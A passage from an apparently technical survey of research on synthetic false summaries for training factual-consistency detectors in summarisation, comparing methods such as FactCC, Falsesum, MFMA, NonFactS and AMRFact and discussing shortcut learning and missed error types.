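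Neither synthetic set had a mix of errors similar to that in real summaries. Two thirds of the errors in the swap data were intrinsic, a larger share than in XSum but a smaller one than in CNN/DailyMail, and many of these were pronoun swaps. In the paraphrase data, about half were intrinsic. Even where the proportions are closer, the errors differ, because swapping one name for another does not reproduce the error of wrongly combining two events.

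These samples are small. According to *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), the 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries also came from FactCC's collection and were generated by older summarisers, while the XSum summaries came from a recent summariser. The difference in errors between the two datasets could therefore be partly due to the summarisers.

Tang and colleagues also combined the error labels from four studies. On XSum, about 70% of errors were extrinsic, in line with the 2021 figure. On CNN/DailyMail, about half were, far more than Goyal and Durrett had found. Part of this disagreement arises because Tang and colleagues, when converting FRANK's error types to their own, counted all entity errors as extrinsic, though they noted that some are intrinsic. XSum does seem to have a larger share of extrinsic errors than CNN/DailyMail, but the size of the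 difference is less certain. *FEQA* (2020), which has its own human labels, likewise reports more conflicting information on CNN/DailyMail and more invented information on XSum.

### Detection results

Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on 50,000 examples from each synthetic set. Accuracy was between 91% and 98% on held-out examples, which were made in the same way but not used for training. Goyal and Durrett then tested the detectors on natural errors, using FactCC's labelled sentences for CNN/DailyMail and Maynez and colleagues' labels for XSum. The table gives balanced accuracy for detectors that learn from one label per summary.

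| Training data | CNN/DailyMail (%) | XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps (Ent-C) | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| Paraphrases (Gen-C) | 64.4 | 54.2 |

The best result on CNN/DailyMail for any detector trained on synthetic data was 76.7%. The held-out scores did not predict the collapse on XSum. Held-out examples come from the same program as the training examples, so they have the same kinds of error and the same telltale phrasing. A high score on them shows that the detector has learned to recognise the program's output, which may not include the errors a summariser makes.

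Laban and colleagues found the same pattern with independently trained versions. FactCC and the 2020 DAE model both scored 75.9% on FactCC's test sentences, but only 57.6% and 50.8% on XSum. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so a badly placed cutoff cannot be the main reason for the low XSum scores. A simple program that checked the summary for names missing from the article did better on XSum, at 63.3%, without learning from any false summaries. It scored just 55.0% on FactCC's sentences, which again suggests that the two datasets contain different errors.

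Goyal and Durrett next trained detectors on 2,000 of the XSum summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported words for Maynez and colleagues. They converted these marks into labels for arcs and trained DAE on them. DAE reached 78.7% on other XSum summaries, compared with 65.6% for a detector trained with one label per summary.

On XSum, training on 2,000 human labels gave better results than training on 50,000 synthetic ones, and including the position of the errors added another 13 points. The comparison favours the human labels somewhat, because the training and test summaries came from the same summarisers and the same annotation project. But the XSum-trained DAE kept most of its advantage when Tang and colleagues later tested it on XSum summaries by newer systems, including BART and PEGASUS, with labels from other annotators. It scored 70.2%, significantly better than every other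 detector they tested, including several based on ChatGPT.

Training on human labels worked less well across datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on human-labelled XSum summaries scored 55.9%, compared with 72.3% for a detector trained on simple swaps. The errors in XSum's one-sentence summaries are mostly invented details, so the training data includes few of the botched compressions that are common on CNN/DailyMail.

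The 55.9% probably understates what the detector had learned. On the same 503 CNN/DailyMail summaries, Tang and colleagues got 70.4% from the XSum-trained DAE by averaging its arc probabilities and choosing a threshold on other labelled summaries from FactCC. Every detector they tested needed a higher threshold, on average, for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum. They attribute this to XSum's freer wording, which lowers the scores of even its consistent summaries. The XSum-trained detector could therefore tell many good CNN/DailyMail summaries from bad ones, but it needed a threshold chosen with labelled CNN/DailyMail examples, and someone moving to a new domain may not have such data.

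### What counts as an error on XSum

The result on XSum also depends on the definition of an error, because the annotators for Maynez and colleagues marked unsupported words even when the words were true. For example, one reference summary in Goyal and Durrett's slides calls a coin "medieval", which is true but not stated in the article.

Across the four summarisers that Maynez and colleagues studied, an average of 76.6% of summaries contained unsupported content, and only 5.1% of all summaries were unsupported but true. A detector that judged truth perfectly would therefore pass every consistent summary and flag about 93% of those labelled inconsistent, for a balanced accuracy of about 97%. Disagreement over true additions would lower its balanced accuracy by about three points, so it cannot explain scores close to 50%.

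The kind of error matters much more. On average, 18.4% of the summaries contained an intrinsic error, which is about 24% of those with any unsupported content. A detector that caught every intrinsic error, missed every extrinsic one and raised no false alarms would have a balanced accuracy of ½ × (100 + 24), or 62%. This case is idealised, since the synthetic sets did contain some extrinsic errors, but it shows how low a score can be when the training covers the wrong errors. The detectors trained on synthetic data scored below 62%, so they must also have missed many intrinsic errors or raised many false alarms.

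The definition matters more for newer summarisers. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in BART's XSum summaries. Of these, 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and not factual, a category that included claims they could neither confirm nor refute. About half of BART's additions were therefore true, compared with fewer than 10% for the older summarisers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, and one false detail makes a whole summary false. Still, a detector trained on the XSum labels would reject many of BART's useful additions.

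The labels are also noisy. Cao and colleagues point out that the XSum annotators often marked an entire summary as unsupported when it missed the point of the article, even if it contained correct names. Tang and colleagues found that the XSum and FRANK annotators disagreed on 98 of the roughly 1,000 summaries that both had judged. Mistakes at that rate would lower a good detector's score, but not to chance.

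If missing error types are the main problem, putting more additions in the training data should help. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) describes a method that masks words in a good text, has BART fill the gaps, and then labels each word as invented or not. Unlike a name swap, this can introduce details that appear nowhere in the source.

Synthetic errors may also work better when a detector has few weights to train on them. Laban and colleagues built a version of their SummaC detector that keeps an existing inference model unchanged and learns only 50 weights for combining its scores, using 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples. It got 66.4% on XSum, compared with 58.4% for the version that keeps only the highest score for each summary sentence. It also got 89.5% on FactCC's test sentences. Some of the gain on XSum may come from using all the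 scores instead of the highest one, but with so few weights to adjust, the detector could hardly memorise the peculiarities of swapped names.

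## Models trained to write false summaries, 2022 to 2024

Word swaps and low-ranked paraphrases did not reproduce the errors that summarisers make. In 2022, before researchers commonly prompted large language models for false summaries, several teams trained smaller models to write them. Such a model can rewrite a whole phrase and adjust the grammar around it, which a swap rule cannot do. There were few natural errors to learn from, so most of the teams trained a model to fill in missing parts of reference summaries, then withheld the information it needed to fill them in correctly.

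A negative example has to be false but read naturally, and a training set needs many types of error. These demands conflict because the most natural words to fill a gap in a true sentence are often the true ones. A model that has to avoid them may write nonsense or keep making the same easy type of error.

### Falsesum

In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained the language model T5-base to fill gaps in sentences from CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. Their program splits the article and the summary sentence into predicates (what happened) and arguments (who, to whom, where or how). It drops one argument at random from each fact, puts the main word of each phrase into its dictionary form and shuffles the phrases into two lists. The model then has to match the phrases that belong together and correct their grammar.

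One of the paper's examples is the summary sentence "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges." The program processes it as follows:

1. It lists phrases from the article and the summary. The predicates include "caught", "appear before", "face" and "plead guilty to". The arguments include "the corruption scandal", "many children" and "Two Pennsylvania judges".
2. It replaces randomly chosen phrases in the summary with blanks, which leaves "[blank] [blank] federal fraud charges."
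3. In training, the lists contain the true phrases, and the model learns to pick them out and restore the sentence.
4. To make a negative, the program deletes the true phrases from the lists. The model fills the blanks from what is left and writes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

This is an intrinsic error. The input also includes a control code, "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", that sets the type of error. With the extrinsic code, the program deletes the true phrases during training too, so the model learns to supply phrases that are not on the lists. Given a sentence in which an alliance "is pressing for action at the climate change conference", the model wrote that the alliance "is planning to impose limits on emissions". To encourage smaller errors, the program also strips adjectives and adverbs from 10% of the true phrases, so the model learns to add such details itself.

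Utama and colleagues used 394,774 examples to train the generator and another 262,692 to produce negatives. They added 100,000 Falsesum examples to the 392,702 sentence pairs of MNLI and trained the detector, RoBERTa-base, on the mixture. For comparison, they instead added 100,000 examples from FactCC or from DocNLI, an inference dataset with long texts. The ranking column gives the percentage of 107 articles for which the detector ranked a consistent summary first. The other columns give balanced accuracy. QAGS is a set of labelled summary sentences from both CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

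| Added to MNLI | FactCC (%) | Ranking (%) | QAGS (%) | SummEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.9 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| Nothing, but article sentences scored separately | 72.1 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 55.3 |
| DocNLI | 58.1 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| FactCC | 73.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 | 60.0 |
| Falsesum | 83.5 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |

Falsesum's examples helped more than FactCC's on every test, even though both sets were the same size and came from CNN/DailyMail. Compared with scoring each article sentence separately and using no synthetic data, FactCC's examples did only slightly better on most tests, while Falsesum's did better by 4 to 11 points.

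Falsesum's improvement over FactCC was largest on summary sentences that copy most of their wording from the article. The detector trained on FactCC's data accepted nearly all of these and scored close to 50%. Falsesum's intrinsic negatives reuse the article's phrases in false combinations, which probably trained its detector not to rely on matching words.

Utama and colleagues also removed parts of the data while keeping the total at 100,000. Without the intrinsic negatives, the average score fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, about the level of FactCC. Without the extrinsic ones, it fell to 72.0%. It fell to 73.1% when they kept either the true or the false version of each summary, but not both. They attribute the importance of intrinsic errors to the tests' heavy use of CNN/DailyMail. However, many of the negatives made with the extrinsic code contained some other type of error, so the comparison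 doesn't fully separate the effects of the two types.

### MFMA and how much to hide

In *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022) hid parts of both the article and its summary, then had a model fill the gaps in the summary. They called the method MFMA, for "mask-and-fill with masked article". They wanted to avoid the obvious errors a model makes when it fills the gaps without seeing any of the article. In a summary about the football coach Guus Hiddink, such a model called him President of Russia and one of the world's most respected politicians. With a partly masked article, the model still wrote about football but credited him with "successful spells" at Chelsea and Real Madrid.

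A program masks a share of the names and noun phrases in the article *D* and in the reference summary *S*, which gives *D*′ and *S*′. The summariser BART then learns to restore the summary one token *s*ₜ at a time, with the loss

*L* = −Σₜ log *P*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁, *S*′, *D*′)

For MFMA, Lee and colleagues trained BART on half of the CNN/DailyMail training set, then used it to restore masked summaries from the other half. The restored summaries served as the negatives. Unlike in Falsesum's intrinsic setting, the model receives the same kind of input in training and in generation. Its task is always to write the true summary, and it makes errors when too much is masked. The researchers control how false the summaries are by choosing how much to mask.

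In one example, based on an article about Tropical Storm Andrea, 60% of the names and noun phrases in the summary were masked, while the share masked in the article was varied.

| Masked in article | Warning in the summary | Forecast in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Storm warning for parts of the Florida coast | Little change in strength for 48 hours |
| 40% | Storm warning for parts of the Florida coast | Little change in strength for 48 hours |
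| 60% | Tropical storm watch for the west coast of Florida | Little change in strength for 48 hours |
| 80% | Tropical storm warning for parts of the East Coast | Significant increase in strength on Thursday |
| 100% | Tropical storm watch for the west coast of Florida | Hurricane watch for the East Coast |

At 40%, the model restores these statements correctly, so the label "inconsistent" would be wrong. At 80%, the forecast is clearly false but still sounds like part of the story. At 100%, the model can only guess from the rest of the summary, and the forecast sentence becomes garbled.

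Lee and colleagues tried combinations of masking ratios from 20% to 100%. The best detector came from masking 60% of the article's names and noun phrases and 80% of the summary's. Detectors did best when the negatives' similarity to the original summaries, measured by BERTScore, was about 0.8, and worse when it was higher or lower. What they masked mattered even more. Masking single tokens instead of names and noun phrases cut the average balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail from 73.9% to 58.6%, and masking whole sentences cut it to 53.5%.

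The following table gives average balanced accuracy on four sets of labelled summaries from CNN/DailyMail and three from XSum.

| Training negatives | CNN/DailyMail (%) | XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 68.2 | 61.2 |
| DocNLI | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Gaps filled without the article | 62.8 | 54.5 |
| Summary written from the masked article alone | 69.7 | 53.6 |
| MFMA | 73.9 | 60.9 |

Giving the model both masked texts worked better than giving it either one alone. MFMA's lead on CNN/DailyMail comes largely from one test, FactCC's labelled sentences, where it scored 84.5% and FactCC scored 71.3%. Lee and colleagues had used the validation part of that dataset to choose the masking ratios and the final detector. On XSum, MFMA did no better than FactCC's rule-based swaps.

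### NonFactS and SumPhrase

In *NonFactS*, Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2023) generated false summaries without Falsesum's step of extracting predicates and arguments. Their generator, also based on BART, reads an article, half of a summary sentence and a shuffled set of words, and learns to complete the sentence. In training, some of the words come from the missing half. To make false summaries, they supply only other words from the article and mask the reference summary's words wherever they occur in the article. In one example, "Shanghai has long been a unique city in China" became "Shanghai has long been a hub for housing." With 100,000 examples added to MNLI, the detector averaged 77.2% on the four Falsesum tests, three points more than Falsesum. NonFactS can also be used in fields where nobody has written summaries, by removing random sentences from articles and treating them as the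 summaries. Detectors trained this way needed more data, but with 400,000 examples or more they matched or beat those trained on real reference summaries.

Goyal and Durrett had traced many CNN/DailyMail errors to the fusion of two sentences into one, so Takatsuka, Kobayashi and Hayashi (2022) included 72,093 machine-made fusions of article sentences in the training data for SumPhrase, the detector in *Phrase-Level Localization of Inconsistency Errors in Summarization by Weak Supervision*. To get errors, they took the least probable of ten candidates for each fusion. They labelled its arcs by the rules developed for DAE, then merged these into labels for phrases and for the links between phrases. On FactCC's 503 test sentences, a detector trained on the fusions alone reached 81.1%, compared with 73.4% for one trained on paraphrases alone. SumPhrase reached 85.3% with the full mixture, which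 also contains compressed sentences and reference summaries. DAE reached 82.7% with the same mixture, up from 72.1% with paraphrases, so the new data contributed more than the phrase labels did.

### AMRFact and the filtering of negatives

Researchers can't choose which type of error a gap-filling model makes. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *AMRFact* to allow that choice, as swap rules do, while still producing fluent text. They convert each summary sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph whose nodes stand for events, people and things and whose edges show their roles, such as who acts, who undergoes the action and when. They edit the graph to introduce the error, then use another model to turn it back into a sentence.

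The paper's main example is about the tennis player Martina Hingis, who "has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine".

| Error type | Edit to the graph | Printed example, shortened | Share of negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Add or remove a negation, or substitute an opposite | Hingis began a two-year ban after testing positive. | 35.9 |
| Entity | Swap the two participants, or replace a name or number | Kournikova began a two-year ban. | 33.8 |
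| Circumstance | Replace a time or place, or turn permission into obligation | She tested positive in 2014. | 10.6 |
| Discourse link | Change "after" to "before", or reverse cause and effect | Hingis began the ban before testing positive. | 3.7 |
| Out of article | Insert material from elsewhere | Hingis will play at the All England Club. | 16.2 |

The first version of *AMRFact* (2023) explains that its modality edits only strengthen statements, because a weakened statement could still be true. For example, if a council must close a pool, it is also true that it may close it. Other edits can also fail to make a sentence false. The paper's example of a predicate error is that Hingis began a ban, which is true, since the article reports that she received a two-year suspension for testing positive in 2007.

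Qiu and colleagues therefore added a filter, NegFilter, with two tests. *N* is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the original summary *S*⁺ entails the edited one *S*⁻. *B* is the BARTScore of the edited summary given the article *D*, expressed as an average log probability per token. The filter keeps a negative only if

*N*(*S*⁺, *S*⁻) < 0.9 and *B*(*D*, *S*⁻) > −1.8

Suppose the original is "The pool will shut on 1 June." The first test should reject "The pool will close on 1 June" because it means the same thing. The second should reject "The violin will shut on 1 June" because it no longer fits the article's subject. "The pool will shut on 1 July" should pass both.

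The first test compares the negative with the original summary, not with the article. A negative can therefore pass both tests if it states something true that the original summary left out. One of the negatives that Utama and colleagues print as accidentally true could be an example. The reference summary mentions the Park Service's $9 billion maintenance backlog, and Falsesum's version, which was meant to be false, attributes the backlog to "America's 391 national parks". The article supports this, but the summary doesn't give the number of parks.

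NegFilter rejected most of the 141,570 negatives produced by the graph edits. The final training and validation sets contain about 7,900 of them, or fewer than 6%. Qiu and colleagues also applied the filter to data from FactCC and Falsesum. They tested the resulting detectors on 559 CNN/DailyMail and 558 XSum summaries from Tang and colleagues' benchmark, all written by newer summarisers such as BART and PEGASUS. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after filtering.

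| Data | Training examples | CNN/DailyMail (%) | XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 1,003,355 → 81,270 | 57.6 → 67.9 | 57.2 → 63.8 |
| Falsesum | 287,884 → 25,258 | 50.5 → 52.3 | 54.7 → 59.7 |
| AMRFact | 283,140 → 13,834 | 64.4 → 72.3 | 57.8 → 64.1 |

Filtering helped in every case, even though it left the detectors far fewer examples to learn from. It mattered more than how the negatives were made. Averaged over the two datasets, filtering added 8.4 points for FactCC and 7.1 for AMRFact. AMRFact's graph edits beat FactCC's swaps by 3.7 points without filtering and 2.4 with it.

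The filter's effect is uncertain for two reasons. Qiu and colleagues chose its thresholds using labelled natural errors from the benchmark's validation set, so these detectors do not rely on synthetic errors alone. The researchers also started from a model already trained on MNLI. A smaller training set changes such a model less, so filtering might preserve useful knowledge no matter which examples it removes. Training on a random sample of the same size would help show whether the choice of examples matters, but the paper does not report such a test.

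AMRFact's average of 68.2% is about equal to the 67.9% of G-Eval, a method that prompts GPT-4 Turbo to score the summary. On XSum, AMRFact scored 64.1%, below G-Eval at 65.8% and a version of SummaC at 65.0%, although the paper describes it as tied for first place. The differences are within the margin of error. Falsesum did worse than FactCC here, the opposite of what Utama and colleagues found. The newer summarisers may be one reason. The training also differed, since Qiu and colleagues did not mix the synthetic examples with MNLI pairs.

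### False, natural and varied

The five papers measured different things, so their methods are hard to rank. Utama and colleagues tested how natural their false summaries were by training a classifier to tell them from true ones without the article. Such a classifier can beat chance only by detecting odd wording or implausible claims, so accuracy near 50% suggests the false summaries are natural. Soleimani and colleagues repeated this test for NonFactS and Falsesum.

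| Method | Is it false? | Does it read naturally? | Are the errors varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Yes for 86% of intrinsic and 81% of extrinsic negatives, checked by hand | Accuracy without the article 69%, compared with 82% for FactCC | Requested type obtained in 94% of intrinsic and 65% of extrinsic cases |
| MFMA | Judged indirectly, from the detector's results at each masking ratio | Similarity to the original summary of about 0.8 worked best | Measured as differences among four negatives from one summary |
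| NonFactS | Yes for 85% of 100 negatives, checked by hand | Accuracy without the article 68.5%, compared with 69.3% for Falsesum | More new three- and four-word sequences than Falsesum, but fewer new words |
| SumPhrase | Labels assigned by rule to each phrase | No direct measure | Intrinsic errors only |
| AMRFact | Filtered with an NLI model | Coherence 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for FactCC, as rated by GPT-4 Turbo | Five types in known proportions |

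The hand checks imply that about one in six of Falsesum's negatives is true. If half of its 100,000 examples are negatives, about 8,000 are mislabeled. Many of these probably read very well. In one example from Utama and colleagues, the reference summary says that cocktail sales have risen by more than 10%, and the generator wrote "Cocktails have soared in popularity over the past two years." Another negative is correctly labeled but makes no sense. It began as a sentence about the footballer Luis Suarez, who took three minutes to get his first assist for Barcelona. In Falsesum's version he "took three minutes to ignite symbolism", which a detector could reject without reading the article.

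Wrong labels also make the test of naturalness harder to interpret. A mislabelled negative is a good summary, so a classifier without access to the article has little basis for rejecting it. Some of Falsesum's advantage over FactCC on this test may therefore come from mislabelled negatives.

NonFactS scored lower than Falsesum on QAGS (72.5% compared with 75.1%). Soleimani and colleagues suspect this is because the QAGS annotators labelled ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, whereas NonFactS generates only grammatical ones. Some summarisers do produce ungrammatical text, and a detector trained on well-written false summaries has few ungrammatical examples to learn from.

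AMRFact has the best evidence on variety. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify 1,000 Falsesum negatives, and it found only five discourse link errors. When they removed this type from AMRFact's own data, the score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 72.3% to 65.0%, the largest drop for any of the five types. The type accounts for only 3.7% of the negatives, or about 290 examples, so part of the drop may be a chance difference between training runs.

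None of the gap-filling methods solved the problem that Goyal and Durrett had found with XSum. Soleimani and colleagues compared detectors on the SummaC benchmark:

| Detector | FactCC's test sentences (%) | XSumFaith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 75.9 | 57.6 |
| Falsesum | 87.7 | 51.1 |
| NonFactS | 89.3 | 53.2 |

The newer detectors use a stronger pretrained model than FactCC, which may explain part of their gain on CNN/DailyMail, but they did worse on XSum. Most XSum errors are extrinsic, meaning they add information that is not in the article, while these generators mainly recombine what is there. Falsesum often copied a phrase from its input list even when given the code for extrinsic errors, and NonFactS takes its prompt words from the article. Soleimani and colleagues instead blame noisy XSum labels, because training on false summaries made from XSum brought no significant improvement.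 AMRFact's use of material from unrelated documents should help with extrinsic errors, but removing that material lowered its XSum score by only 1.8 points. Qiu and colleagues examined 50 inconsistent summaries that AMRFact had missed and found that 14 contained information from outside the article, which was true in 8 cases.

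## Shortcuts and missed error types, 2022 to 2024

Detectors that correctly classified more than 90% of new synthetic errors did far worse on natural ones, and better generators closed only part of the gap. One reason is that a detector can learn a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but does not depend on whether the document supports the summary. Another is that the training data may lack the types of error that summarisers make.

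### Copied wording as a shortcut

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared detectors with measures too simple to identify an error. For summaries, they used two measures of copying. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the article. Density is the average length of the stretches copied from the article.

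A summary made of copied sentences is usually faithful, so copying is a useful clue. But it cannot distinguish true summaries from false ones that copy just as much. The article about Marlow Bay says that the pool will shut on 1 June. The false sentence "The pool will shut on 1 July" copies six words in a row, while the true sentence "From June, bathers must go elsewhere" copies only "June".

Durmus and colleagues tested FactCC and the version of DAE that learned from human labels. They used the SummEval ratings of 16 summarisers.

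| Detector | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density alone agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. A good detector should correlate somewhat with density, since copied summaries are more faithful. The ratings' correlation with density is about 0.4, so a perfect detector's would be about the same, or somewhat higher after allowing for noise in the ratings. Both detectors exceed that, DAE by a wide margin.

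DAE's result shows that training on human labels does not prevent shortcuts. FactCC probably learned its shortcut from the way its training data was corrupted. An unedited document sentence is one long copied stretch, and a swapped name or an added "not" breaks it in two. This would also explain why the detector that Utama and colleagues trained on FactCC's data accepted nearly every sentence that copied heavily from the article.

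### Training against the shortcut

Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each measure put two summarisers in the same order as the human ratings. They repeated the check within a group of summarisers that were faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5) but copied relatively little (density below 30). The last two rows of the table show detectors they trained on FactCC's synthetic data, using the pretrained model Electra.

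| Measure | All pairs ranked correctly (%) | Pairs within the faithful, low-copying group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Electra, ordinary training | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| Electra, trained against density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Within the group, density is a poor way to distinguish the summarisers because they all copy similarly small amounts of text. FactCC and DAE also fail at this task, where guessing would score 50%. The group included the best abstractive summarisers of the time, so the detectors were least reliable for the comparisons that mattered most.

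The last detector has an extra output that tries to predict density from the encoder's representation of the text. This output learns to predict density as well as it can, while the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult. If *L*ₗₐᵦₑₗ is the ordinary loss and *L*density is the loss of the extra output, training changes the encoder to reduce

*L*ₗₐᵦₑₗ − λ *L*density

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The resulting detector's correlation with density was 0.28, less than half of FactCC's. Its accuracy within the group was 59.2%, more than twice that of the same model with ordinary training, although both learned from the same corrupted sentences. Those sentences evidently contained useful information that ordinary training had not extracted. However, 59.2% is only modestly better than guessing, and it is imprecise because a subset of 16 summarisers yields few pairs.

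The scores of detectors of bad dialogue replies also correlated with length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. MAUDE learned to tell real replies from replies with added noise. On one set of conversations, its scores correlated more strongly with perplexity (0.37) than with human ratings (0.30). The scores of USL-H, which combines three aspects of quality, correlated about as strongly with length (0.51) as with human ratings (0.50). Neither length nor perplexity takes account of what the other speaker said. On a second set of conversations, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of the trained detectors did.

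### Empty phrases and remembered facts

Later detectors also rely on shortcuts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier judged it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the classifier was wrong and not close to undecided. All six detectors they tested did worse on the hard summaries. The method itself partly causes this gap, because summaries that annotators mislabelled are also likely to end up in the hard group.

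Their other experiment is more convincing. They added the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" to the end of summaries, which changes no facts. The scores of four detectors, including UniEval and SummaC, rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Correcting real errors by hand raised the scores by about as much, except for SummaC's, which did not rise at all. In one example, the detector AlignScore gave a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 a score of 0.33. Adding a sentence stating that the summary matched the document raised this to 0.76. Some of the effect may come from averaging, since a detector that averages its scores over sentences will give a higher score after any harmless addition.

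GPT-4o-mini, a language model prompted to give a score, hardly reacted to these phrases, but it sometimes relied on what it already knew instead of on the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support false claims. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above one that the altered article supported. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. Qiu and colleagues suspected the same problem in AMRFact, which passed a summary that correctly called Martyn Williams a former Wales captain, although the article did not mention this.

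### Hiding the document

Utama and colleagues judged how natural their false summaries were with a classifier that sees the summary but not the document. This test also reveals traces of corruption. It comes from natural language inference, where the text to be judged is called the hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied it to ten datasets and recommended that reports on new datasets include it.

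Utama and colleagues ran the test with three classifiers of increasing strength. The simplest averages the word vectors, so it ignores word order. The second, an LSTM, is an older kind of neural network that reads the words in sequence. The strongest is RoBERTa.

| Classifier without the document | FactCC (%) | DocNLI (%) | Falsesum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 50.8 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
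| Averaged word vectors | 60.4 | 70.4 | 56.1 |
| LSTM | 68.3 | 73.0 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 82.2 | 78.5 | 69.4 |

The traces seem to differ between datasets. In DocNLI, word choice alone is enough to predict many of the labels, perhaps because a language model supplied the replacements. FactCC takes its replacement names and numbers from the article, so its vocabulary is less predictive. RoBERTa still does well on FactCC, probably because it detects phrases whose words do not fit together, such as "on 1998".

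A simple model helps to interpret these percentages. Suppose that the wording settles the label for a share *k* of the examples and that the classifier guesses on the rest. On a balanced dataset, its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *k* + ½(1 − *k*), so *k* = 2*a* − 1

For RoBERTa-base, *k* is about 64% for FactCC and 39% for Falsesum, so a detector could learn to label nearly two thirds of FactCC's examples without using the article. The true share may be higher, because a stronger classifier can find more traces. With RoBERTa-large, Soleimani and colleagues got 73.5% on Falsesum and 72.1% on their own NonFactS data.

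The test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a detector uses it when given the document. It also cannot detect reliance on copying, because coverage and density depend on both the document and the summary. A dataset could therefore pass the test and still train a detector to favor summaries that copy the document's wording.

*DocNLI* (2021) describes a remedy. On the first version of the dataset, a classifier that never saw the premise did surprisingly well, apparently by recognising which summaries were fake. The researchers then added pairs in which real and fake summaries also serve as premises. A fake summary can now be labelled correct if its premise supports it, and a real one can be labelled wrong. Across the extended training data, real and fake summaries have each label equally often, so recognising a fake no longer reveals the label. Utama and colleagues nevertheless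 got 78.5% on DocNLI without the premise. Either the balancing left other cues in place, or their sample did not preserve the balance.

### Coreference and discourse link errors in FRANK

Even a detector without shortcuts may miss errors unlike those in its training data. In 2024, Luo and colleagues tested two strong detectors for such gaps, using FRANK's summaries. One, MFMA, was trained on summaries in which a model had filled in masked names and noun phrases. The other, SummaC-Conv, is the version of SummaC that adds 50 trained weights to an existing inference model. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent summaries of each error type that the detectors labeled consistent.

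| Error type | Missed by MFMA (%) | Missed by SummaC-Conv (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Discourse link | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| Grammatical | 30.6 | 31.6 |
| Relation (predicate) | 21.9 | 18.1 |
| Entity | 20.6 | 23.4 |
| Circumstance | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Out-of-article | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Other | 87.5 | 75.0 |

Both detectors missed a coreference error involving an Australian politician, Mr Katter. In the article, he says the government believes Mr Gordon would quit after being accused of domestic violence. The summary reads "Mr Katter said he would quit after he was accused of domestic violence." Every word appears in the article, but the summariser cut Gordon's name, so "he" refers to Katter.

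Both missed a discourse link error in a summary about the footballer Andros Townsend. According to the article, the pundit Paul Merson criticised Townsend after a match for Tottenham against Burnley. Townsend later scored for England against Italy and answered Merson on Twitter. In the summary, Merson has another dig at Townsend "after scoring for England against Italy". Both events happened, but the summary links them wrongly, and its grammar even suggests that Merson scored the goal.

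FactCC's pronoun swap produces a different error. Applied to the article's sentence about Gordon, it might change "he" to "she" and leave both men's names in place. A detector can reject the result because "she" doesn't fit anyone mentioned, or because it differs from the word in the article. In the real summary, "he" is unchanged and fits Katter. To find the error, a detector must work out that "he" means Gordon in the article but Katter in the summary. Training on swapped pronouns gives it little practice at this. A closer imitation of the real error would keep the pronoun and delete the name it refers to.

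Pagnoni and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that synthetic errors need to go beyond pronoun swaps. They left out one group of errors at a time and measured how much each detector's correlation with human judgements fell. Leaving out coreference and discourse link errors barely changed FactCC's correlation, which suggests that it detected few of them. These errors also made up a larger share of the mistakes by BERTSum and BART than of those by older summarisers. The newer models had mainly reduced errors within single statements.

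### How reliable are the miss rates?

There are few discourse link errors. The smallest set that fits the published percentages has 21 summaries, of which MFMA would have missed 14 and SummaC-Conv 12. At that size, the 95% interval for MFMA's miss rate would run from about 45% to 83%.

Differences in miss rates between error types also partly reflect differences between datasets. All the coreference and discourse link errors come from CNN/DailyMail, because FRANK's XSum summaries have only one sentence. About 95% of the XSum summaries in the test set are inconsistent, and these make up nearly two thirds of all the inconsistent summaries. A detector that gives low scores to XSum's freer wording will flag most of them without identifying any error. This lowers the miss rates for out-of-article and entity errors, but not for coreference errors.

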